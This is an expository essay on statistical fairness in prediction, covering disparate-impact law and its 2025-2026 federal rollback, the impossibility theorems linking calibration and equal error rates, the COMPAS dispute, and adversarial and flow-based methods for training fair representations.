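Insurance regulators have looked at regression coefficients instead. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a draft regulation in Colorado would have insurers fit a model without the protected attribute, refit it with the attribute included, and flag any variable whose coefficient changes as possibly contributing to unfair discrimination. New York requires insurers to show that their variables are not proxies that may result in unlawful discrimination, and the paper argues that the same analysis could meet this requirement. The check works well on the résumé example, where the coefficient for a maths degree falls from 1.2 to zero once the model includes sex.

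Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, examines how a model reaches its decisions. Ferrara uses an "Equal Treatment Inspector" to guess each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for them. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. Another method tests whether a ranking still depends on group among people with the same legitimate features. The result depends on which features the auditor counts as legitimate, and a blind predictor passes automatically if all its inputs count.

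We can try three of these checks on the initial music test and on the earlier medical test, which has equal error rates in two groups with base rates of 60% and 30%:

| Check | Music test | Medical test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of evidence about group, B | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Regression coefficient without group, then with it | 0.810, 0.812 | 0.714, 0.680 |
| Best accuracy in guessing group | 52.5% | 60.5% |
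| True positive rates | 85.8%, 95.3% | 80%, 80% |
| False positive rates | 9.3%, 9.8% | 10%, 10% |

All three checks flag the medical test more strongly than the music test, although only the music test leads to unequal error rates. The medical test reveals group because the disease is more common in one group, and its coefficient shifts because group helps predict the disease. None of the checks compares people with the same true outcome. That is reasonable for checks designed to detect hidden use of group, but an organisation that wants equalized odds still needs that comparison.

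### The law on using the attribute

If the music model is given each person's sex, a woman who failed the initial test receives a score of 0.136 and a man who failed it receives 0.050. In American law, this difference based on sex invites a claim of disparate treatment, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes as intentional harm based on race, sex or another prohibited motive. The other main theory of discrimination, disparate impact, covers a seemingly neutral policy that causes disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. Constitutional claims require intent, but some statutes also allow claims of disparate impact.

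The law is less clear about developers who use group data in training but withhold it from the finished model, as Anthis and Veitch do. Sharma writes that nobody has definitively established whether this is permissible.

Disparate-impact cases usually begin with selection rates, not error rates. Under a traditional rule of thumb in employment, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's suggests disparate impact. The music test's predictions would pass, because 47.5% is about nine-tenths of 52.5%. Decisions based on the medical test would fail, with rates of 31% and 52%. A low ratio doesn't prove a violation, since the decision-maker can justify the practice. An accurate test with equal error rates would be easier to justify than most. But the music test could avoid scrutiny altogether because its ratio is above four-fifths.

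Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bradley's *From Order to Regulation* (2026) reports that the order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists the departments of Transportation, the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture among those that followed. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

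The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the change in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

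The Justice Department announced on 9 June 2026 that it considers the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. It argues that disparate-impact liability can lead and "even coerce" employers to make decisions based on race (quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*). The opinion binds only the EEOC (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). It doesn't amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, and private and state-law claims survive (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*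 (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have announced that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections.

Suppose an employer used a test like the initial music test to choose hires. On the Justice Department's view, the employer would only need to show that the test is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A woman who challenged it would have to prove that the test caused the unequal outcomes and offer an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less disparity. A test that measured women's aptitude as accurately as men's could be such an alternative, since it would predict better and close the gap. Adding sex to the model would expose the employer to a claim of disparate treatment, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it wouldn't change any decisions.

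## Different base rates and the conflict with calibration

Group membership can be irrelevant to a prediction in two ways, and each supports a different fairness criterion. Under class-conditional independence, X ⊥ A | Y, the features carry no information about group among people with the same true outcome. This guarantees equalized odds for any blind predictor. The alternative is

Y ⊥ A | X,

which means that group carries no information about the outcome among people with the same features. I will call such features sufficient. A lender with sufficient features gains nothing from learning an applicant's group, because the chance of repayment is the same either way. A blind score equal to that chance is calibrated by group.

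The medical test from earlier satisfies class-conditional independence but is not sufficient. When the groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, a positive result is more likely to be correct in the group where the disease is more common. In the lending example, income was sufficient because it alone determined the chance of repayment, but accepting only high earners gave unequal error rates.

### Why the two conditions rarely hold together

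Suppose some features satisfy both conditions, and take a feature value x and an outcome y that can occur together. Then

P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | X = x, Y = y) = P(A = a | X = x).

Under class-conditional independence, group a's share of the people with feature value x and outcome y depends only on y, while under sufficiency it depends only on x. If both conditions hold and every combination of x and y can occur, the share must be the same for every combination. Group a then makes up the same share of people with Y = 1 as of people with Y = 0, so the base rates are equal. Because this share is also the same at every feature value, A must be independent of X and Y together.

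If features satisfy both conditions for a yes-or-no outcome and even one feature value occurs with both outcomes, the base rates must be equal, because that value links the people with Y = 1 to the people with Y = 0. So when base rates differ, features can satisfy both conditions only if they determine the outcome completely, like a test that is never wrong.

The proof also works with a decision or a score in place of X. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, define calibration as Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, which is equalized odds with the decision and the outcome swapped. (Calibration by group also requires the score to equal the actual share of people with Y = 1.)

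### What equal error rates cost

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of Y = 1 divided by the probability of Y = 0. If p is the base rate in group a, then

odds of Y = 1 given x and a = p/(1 − p) × P(X = x | A = a, Y = 1)/P(X = x | A = a, Y = 0).

Under class-conditional independence, the last factor is the same in every group. For a positive result on the medical test, it is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The base odds are 1.5 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1. A positive result raises them to 12 and 3.4, or probabilities of disease of 0.92 and 0.77. After a negative result, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.09. With either result, the odds of disease are 3.5 times as high in group 0 as in group 1, because the base odds differ by that factor.

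A score that ignores group must assign the same number to everyone with the same result. If the groups are of equal size, the best values are 0.87 for a positive result and 0.15 for a negative one. The average score is 0.52 in group 0, where 60% have the disease, and 0.38 in group 1, where 30% do. The score therefore understates the risk in group 0 and overstates it in group 1, even though decisions based on it have equal error rates in both groups.

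A doctor who knows a patient's group therefore has a reason to use it when interpreting the result. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove that this problem is general. They call a classifier fair to act on if, for any set of possible actions and payoffs, a decision-maker who ignores group does almost as well as one who uses it. A classifier can have both this property and approximate equalized odds only if the base rates are nearly equal or the features determine the outcome. Otherwise, a rational judge or doctor would do better in some decisions by treating the groups differently, which can make the error rates of the final decisions unequal again.

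### What calibration costs

Now suppose a score is always 0.2 or 0.8 and is calibrated in both groups. Half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1 receive the high score. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are these:

| Score | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

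If a decision-maker accepts everyone with a high score, the true positive rate is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.06. A high score is equally reliable in both groups, and adding group membership would not improve the prediction. But half the people with Y = 1 in group 1 have low scores, compared with a fifth in group 0.

### The impossibility theorems

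Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses this trade-off in one equation. Let the predictive value, PPV, be the share of people with Y = 1 among those who receive the decision 1. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up a share p × TPR of the group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the false positives by the true positives gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

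FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

When two groups have different base rates, a predictor generally can't satisfy equalized odds and also have the same predictive value for both groups. If the groups' predictive values and true positive rates are equal, their false positive rates generally differ.

A predictor that makes no false positive errors is an exception. Consider a test that detects 80% of diseased people and never flags a healthy one. Its false positive rate is 0 and its positive predictive value is 100% in every group. But if the base rates are 60% in one group and 30% in another, people who test negative have a 23% chance of disease in the first group and 8% in the second, so calibration still fails.

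Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, close this gap by considering the whole score. They require three things:

- The score is calibrated by group.
- People with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- People with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan) considers three requirements for a score: it is calibrated within each group, its average among people with positive outcomes is the same in every group, and so is its average among people with negative outcomes. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction. Equalized odds for a score is stricter than the two conditions on averages, because it requires the whole distributions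 to match. The theorem therefore also shows that a calibrated score can't satisfy equalized odds outside those two cases.

The proof is short. Let m₁ be the average score among people with Y = 1 and m₀ the average among people with Y = 0. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate, so

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, or equivalently m₀ = p × (1 − m₁ + m₀).

Both groups have the same m₁ and m₀. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

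(p₀ − p₁) × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = 0.

If the base rates differ, the second factor must be zero. The equation for m₀ then gives m₀ = 0, so m₁ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with Y = 1 has a score of 1 and everyone with Y = 0 has a score of 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues' scoring rule doesn't use group membership directly, and they assume that group adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. But the features may fully determine group, so the theorem also covers predictors that use it. They also prove that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

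*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict to every pair of the three main criteria. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. The conflict between demographic parity and calibration is the easiest to see, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages differ, while demographic parity requires them to be equal.

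They also quantify the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision, add the gap in acceptance rates to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The sum must be at least

|p₀ − p₁| × |TPR − FPR|

for the rates in either group. A decision with equal error rates, like the one based on the medical test, meets this bound exactly. Bargh and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from the same conflict. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use.

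Smola and Smola prove a stronger result in the theorem that gives their paper its title. If the groups' feature distributions differ at all, even with equal base rates, a predictor can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. I find this less worrying than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the violated criterion may compare something that has no bearing on the decision.

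### COMPAS

These theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants in an article titled *Machine Bias*. *Machine Bias* reports that the score draws on 137 questions, none of which asks about race. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, which developed the score, told ProPublica that it is hard to avoid items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out reduces accuracy. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret, but both sides of the dispute treat the score as blind to race.

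ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the analysis counts 5 and above as higher risk.

| Score | Black, rearrested | Black, not rearrested | White, rearrested | White, not rearrested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
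| Lower risk | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and true positive rates of 72% and 52%, respectively. So it violates equalized odds, at least when we take rearrest as the true outcome. If the score ignores race, its inputs must violate class-conditional independence.

Northpointe rejected the accusation. *Response to ProPublica*, from Equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, objects that ProPublica's statistics ignored the difference in base rates and maintains that the score is equally accurate for both races. In the table, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores were rearrested. Reoffending rates were also similar for defendants with the same individual score. Corbett-Davies (2016) reported that among defendants with a score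 of seven, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe measured different error rates. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk score, and Northpointe measured how many of the people with such scores did not reoffend. The two rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is what Northpointe measured. By that definition, the rate was slightly higher for white defendants (41%) than for Black defendants (37%).

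ProPublica also reported, based on a regression, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Equivant calls ProPublica's regressions misspecified. If COMPAS ignores race, the remaining difference must come from inputs the regression left out or from how it modelled the ones it included.

The data also have a flaw. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped recently scored people who were not rearrested, because it had less than two years of data on them, but kept those who were. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. It also inflated the predictive values but hardly changed the error rates, as expected when inclusion in the data depends on the outcome.

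Chouldechova's equation shows how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. In these data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so the base odds are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate is 1.38 times as high, and their slightly better predictive value contributes a factor of 0.85. Multiplying the three gives 1.91, the ratio of the two false positive rates. Chouldechova also found that the imbalance persists at other cut-offs, including seven, which some critics preferred.

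The title of ProPublica's later article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, overstates the point. Different base rates make a gap in error rates inevitable only if the predictive values have to be equal. Smola and Smola's bound confirms this. With these base rates, a decision as informative as COMPAS needs gaps in acceptance and error rates that add up to only 3.5 percentage points, but COMPAS's gaps add up to 45.

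The same article reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. That is close to the 70% her equation gives when the white group's odds are multiplied by 1.63. A judge would then have to interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Chouldechova said of equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently."

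### Calibrated scores and equal error rates at one cut-off

The conflict is weaker for someone who needs only one set of decisions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when a calibrated score can give equal error rates at a given cut-off that is the same for every group. Here is an example with 2,000 people in each group and a blind score with four values:

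| Score | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 375 | 375 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 750 | 125 | 375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The score is calibrated in both groups, although the base rates are 50% and 25%. If a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.5, the true positive rate is 0.75 and the false positive rate is 0.25 in both groups.

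This doesn't contradict the theorems. The predictive values differ (75% and 50%) because the accepted people in group 0 include many with a score of 1. Calibration is a condition on people with the same score, so the mix of scores above the cut-off can differ between groups. The average score among people with Y = 1 also differs, and the error rates are unequal at any other informative cut-off. If the score had only one value on each side of the cut-off, calibration would make the predictive values equal, and this way of combining calibration with equal error rates would no longer work.

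Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar also give an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score of this kind, and report that it removes the gap in COMPAS error rates while keeping the score calibrated. A developer needs group data to find such a score, and the error rates would no longer be equal if a court later changed the cut-off.

### Which criterion matters

The old principle of fairness that like cases should be treated alike supports both sides in the COMPAS dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Two defendants may be alike because neither will reoffend or because both have the same estimated risk.

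The argument for equal error rates is about who suffers when a prediction is wrong. Nathan Srebro, who helped to define equalized odds, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova shows that if every defendant labeled high-risk receives the same extra time, the average sentences of Black and white defendants who would not reoffend differ by that extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, ten extra months for each high-risk defendant would mean that, among those who would not reoffend, Black defendants receive about two months more on average than white defendants.

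Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fair predictor need not have equal error rates. He imagines people in two rooms, each with a coin whose bias is known, and a predictor that uses only that bias to forecast whether the coin will land heads. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the coins in the first room have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in the second room half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The base rate is 50% in both rooms. The best predictor forecasts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. Its true positive rate is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second, and its false positive rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second.

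Nobody could predict better, and the forecast does not use the room, so it is hard to see how the predictions are unfair to anyone. Hedden concludes that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness. Violating the others may still be evidence of unfairness, and he separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of decisions based on it.

Error rates also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose the earlier score of 0.2 or 0.8 estimates the risk of reoffending. If the police arrested another 1,500 people from group 0, all with a score of 0.2, a fifth of each group would have a high score and the error rates would match. No one would be better off, and 1,500 more people would have been arrested. In a talk summary, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, the statistician Sharad Goel warns more broadly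 that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect.

But Goel also considers calibration a weak guarantee. Suppose a lender stops looking at the files of group 1 and gives everyone in it a score equal to the group's base rate, 0.32. The score is still calibrated, but with a cut-off of one half, the lender rejects the whole group, including all 320 people who would repay. This neglect violates equalized odds but not calibration. Hu, in work that the encyclopedia discusses, adds that a score calibrated for Black and white people won't be calibrated for every other way of dividing them unless it is perfectly accurate, so the score doesn't mean the same thing for everyone.

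A reply to Hedden, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria aren't necessary for every system but denies that his argument covers most automated systems in use today. I think this is right, because in the coin example there is nothing else to know, whereas a real developer chooses what to measure and may measure it less accurately for one group, as the music course did with women's aptitude. Lazar and Stone, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, offer a criterion that fits this case better: a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

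Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that makes the choice of criterion depend on the decision. People who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. If only actual future crime justifies detention, people who won't reoffend should face the same chance of detention, which requires equal false positive rates. If a high estimated risk is enough, people with the same risk should face the same chance, and a common cut-off on a calibrated score achieves that. A court can't observe future crime when it decides, which is a reason to use risk as the justification. Because of that limitation, defendants who would not have reoffended can be detained, and in Broward County such defendants were more often labelled higher risk if they were Black.

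## Training a predictor to meet the condition

Features that violate class-conditional independence may still contain information that satisfies it. In the earlier savings example, among people with the same repayment outcome, the groups differ only in whether they use banks or credit unions. A lender can therefore satisfy the condition by using only whether a person has any savings as the input.

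Such a summary is too hard to find by hand for an image or a hundred features. A developer can instead train a model, called an encoder, to turn the features X into a representation Z, usually a list of numbers, that satisfies Z ⊥ A | Y. A second model predicts the outcome from Z alone. Training requires each person's group and outcome, but the finished system needs only X. The proof for features also applies to Z, so if Z satisfies the condition, the error rates are equal across groups.

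Sometimes no informative blind representation meets the condition. A blind decision rule with equal error rates across groups is a two-valued representation that meets it. Such a representation therefore exists exactly when an informative blind rule, possibly randomized, meets the condition. If the only feature is binary and violates the condition, neither exists.

### One adversary for each outcome

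Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train the encoder against two adversaries, which are models that guess a person's group from Z. One adversary sees only people with Y = 1 and the other only people with Y = 0. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of people from the training data and compute Z for each of them.
2. Predict their outcomes from Z and measure the predictor's errors.
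3. Have each adversary guess the groups of the people it sees, and measure its errors.
4. Adjust the predictor and the adversaries to reduce their own errors.
5. Adjust the encoder to reduce the predictor's errors and increase the adversaries' errors.

The developer chooses how much weight step 5 gives to the adversaries, and discards them after training.

The measure of error is the balanced error, which is the sum of two error rates. For an adversary, these are the share of group 0 that it assigns to group 1 and the share of group 1 that it assigns to group 0. Guessing at random gives a balanced error of 1, and so does assigning everyone to the larger group. The best possible adversary has a balanced error of 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations among the people it sees. If no adversary can get below 1 for either outcome, both distances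 are zero and Z ⊥ A | Y. (In practice, the models minimize a smooth substitute for this error, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually.)

*Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) applies an adversary to the prediction instead of the representation. The method randomly reassigns the sensitive attributes among people, preserving how the attributes relate to the outcome but breaking any further link to the prediction. The adversary has to distinguish the real combinations of prediction, attribute and outcome from the reshuffled ones. If it can't, the predictor satisfies equalized odds, at least approximately in large samples. The method can handle several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age.

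### Hiding the group altogether

A more common aim is Z ⊥ A, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every group, without conditioning on outcome. I will call this marginal invariance, and Z ⊥ A | Y conditional invariance. Marginal invariance gives demographic parity. Developers train for it using a single adversary that receives everyone's data.

The difference matters when the groups have different base rates. If a disease is more common in group 0, a representation that predicts the disease also helps the single adversary predict the group. The encoder can defeat this adversary only by distorting or discarding information about the disease. An adversary that is given only diseased people can't use disease status to predict the group, because it is the same for all of them.

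There is a simple lower bound on the cost. Suppose a decision accepts the same share q of both groups. In a group with base rate p, at least |p − q| of the decisions must be wrong, because the number of acceptances doesn't match the number of people with Y = 1. The two groups' shares of wrong decisions therefore add up to at least

|p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

In the earlier medical example, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so under demographic parity the shares of wrong decisions in the two groups must add up to at least 30 percentage points, even if the doctor knows exactly who has the disease. Treating everyone who tests positive is wrong for 16% of group 0 and 13% of group 1. These add up to 29 points, so even an imperfect test gives a lower total than any decision with demographic parity.

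Zhao and colleagues compared both aims on the Adult income and COMPAS datasets. The methods with conditional adversaries achieved small equalized-odds gaps on Adult, while the method with a single adversary reduced the demographic-parity gap the most. Their own method also uses balanced error for the outcome. On Adult, where only a quarter of people have Y = 1, this gives that quarter as much weight as everyone else, and total error rose considerably. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are nearly balanced, their method lost the least accuracy of the fair methods.

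### Matching distributions directly

If one adversary fails to predict the group, another model may still succeed. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested three adversarial methods on the Adult dataset with new adversaries. For one method, the kind of adversary used in training predicted a person's sex with 50% accuracy, but a new adversary that first applied simple preprocessing to the representation reached 85%.

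Their alternative uses invertible encoders, which let them calculate how likely any value of Z is in each group. They can then measure the distance between the groups directly and reduce it during training. The calculation also gives an upper limit on any adversary's accuracy. On Adult, the limit was 61%, and the strongest adversary they tried reached 60%. The limit is only as reliable as the estimates of how the features are distributed in each group.

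For features with finitely many values, the method sorts the values by frequency in each group and gives values of the same rank the same code. In the savings example, a lender could give code 1 to banks in group 0 and to credit unions in group 1, code 2 to the reverse, and code 3 to people without savings. Among repayers, each code is then equally common in both groups, and the same is true among non-repayers. These codes predict repayment better than "some savings" does, but the lender has to know an applicant's group to assign them. Balunović and colleagues use a separate encoder for each group, so a predictor built this way is not attribute-blind, even though the model that makes the final prediction does not take A as an input.

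### Seven prediction tasks

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* compares marginal and conditional invariance, mainly using Fair Normalizing Flows, on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks are to predict high income (Adult), a high-level occupation (Dutch census), a community's violent crime rate (Communities and Crime), credit card default (Taiwan) and reoffending (COMPAS). The X-ray tasks are to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The sensitive attribute is race for COMPAS and sex for all the other tasks except Communities and Crime, where it is whether a community's share of Black residents is above the median.

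The researchers widened the differences in base rates by removing positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. On the Dutch data, removing half the women with high-level occupations lowered the women's base rate from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% for men. The table gives the results with half the positive cases removed, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists ordinary training, marginal invariance and conditional invariance, in that order. AUROC is the chance that a random person with Y = 1 gets a higher score than a random person with Y = 0, so 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than chance.

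| Task | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 |
| Edema | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 |

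Conditional invariance had the smallest gap on six of the seven tasks and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.19 on the tabular data and widened the gap on four of the five datasets.

On Communities and Crime, the conditional method did worse than no intervention. The test set has only 400 communities, and the group with the lower base rate includes few high-crime ones. The gap also varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 0.16). I consider this result inconclusive, but it shows that the method can fail when data are scarce.

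Both methods helped on the X-rays, probably because the base rates there are closer together. In the edema test data, 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men have edema. With these base rates, a detector whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 50 points can reach demographic parity with a gap in error rates of only about 5 points, less than the gap under ordinary training.

The strength of the penalty also matters. At medium strength, marginal invariance had smaller equalized-odds gaps than conditional invariance on both X-ray tasks (0.019 against 0.042 for edema, and 0.010 against 0.022 for cardiomegaly). At full strength, the marginal gaps widened to about 0.05. A likely explanation is that ordinary training gives men with a given diagnosis higher scores than women with the same diagnosis, while demographic parity requires the opposite. The error rates would then be nearly equal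 at some intermediate strength. A developer could choose that strength, but would have to measure the error rates to find it.

The choice of threshold changes some of the comparisons. The table uses the threshold that maximizes the difference between true and false positive rates on validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, the marginal and conditional gaps on Adult are both 0.06, because the marginal method then predicts few high incomes for either sex. On the Dutch data, the gap at that threshold is still much larger for marginal invariance (0.22) than for conditional invariance (0.02).

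The paper's appendix of individual training runs contradicts the conditional gap of 0.08 on Adult. It gives gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which are worse than with ordinary training. It also gives larger conditional gaps for the Dutch, Taiwan and COMPAS data. In those runs, the group was much easier to guess among people with the same outcome, so the appendix may list a different version of the model. The other tables agree with the main one, but the Adult result needs checking.

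The paper describes its encoders as blind, but the published form of Fair Normalizing Flows uses a separate encoder for each group. If the tabular experiments did the same, they show that conditional invariance reduces error gaps, but not that a blind predictor can achieve that invariance.

### Calibration and the remaining group information

Conditional invariance makes the predictor slightly worse at ranking people and has a larger effect on calibration, as expected when base rates differ. The researchers measured how far each group's average score was from its average outcome, and the calibration gap is the difference between the two groups in this error. They also trained new models to guess the group from Z, first for everyone and then among people with the same outcome. The last two columns give the highest AUROC these models reached, with the values in each cell in the same order as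 before.

| Task | Calibration gap | Guessing group, everyone | Guessing group, same outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.93, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.85, 0.55 |
| Dutch census | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 | 0.77, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.56 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 | 0.79, 0.55, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.73, 0.57 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.63, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.62, 0.69, 0.53 |
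| COMPAS | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.68, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.63, 0.54 |
| Edema | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 | 0.98, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.98, 0.65, 0.62 |

On the Adult dataset, ordinary training gives scores that are nearly calibrated for both sexes. Training for conditional invariance makes calibration differ between the sexes by 15 percentage points and raises the gap in predictive value from 0.18 to 0.40.

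The Dutch data show why how well the group can be guessed from Z overall is a poor test of fairness. Under marginal invariance, sex is almost impossible to guess from Z overall but easy to guess among people with the same outcome, and error rates differ widely between men and women. Under conditional invariance, sex can still be guessed from Z with an overall AUROC of 0.68, largely because men and women differ in occupation.

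No method removed all the group information, so the experiments test approximate invariance. On the X-rays, the researchers also tried two adversarial methods, one marginal and one conditional, and sex remained recoverable with an AUROC of about 0.95. The error gaps were still smaller on average than under ordinary training. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that an encoder is invariant, and a developer who wants the guarantee at every threshold has to test the representation or score itself.

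Aligning the final score across groups, rather than the whole representation, is enough for equal error rates. On the Dutch data, aligning only the score's distribution within each outcome gave an equalized-odds gap of 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.88. Aligning only its average within each outcome did not help, because two groups can have the same average score but different shares above the threshold. The gap then ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.055 under ordinary training.

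### When the population changes

A hospital may train a model in one year and use it for several more, while a disease spreads faster in one group than in another. Let P be the population used in training and Q the later one. Suppose the base rates change, but within each group the features of diseased people look the same as before, and so do those of healthy people. In symbols, Q(X | A, Y) = P(X | A, Y). For a fixed blind encoder g that satisfied the condition in P,

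Q(Z = z | A = a, Y = y) = Σ Q(X = x | A = a, Y = y), summed over all x with g(x) = z,

= Σ P(X = x | A = a, Y = y), summed over the same x,

= P(Z = z | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z = z | Y = y).

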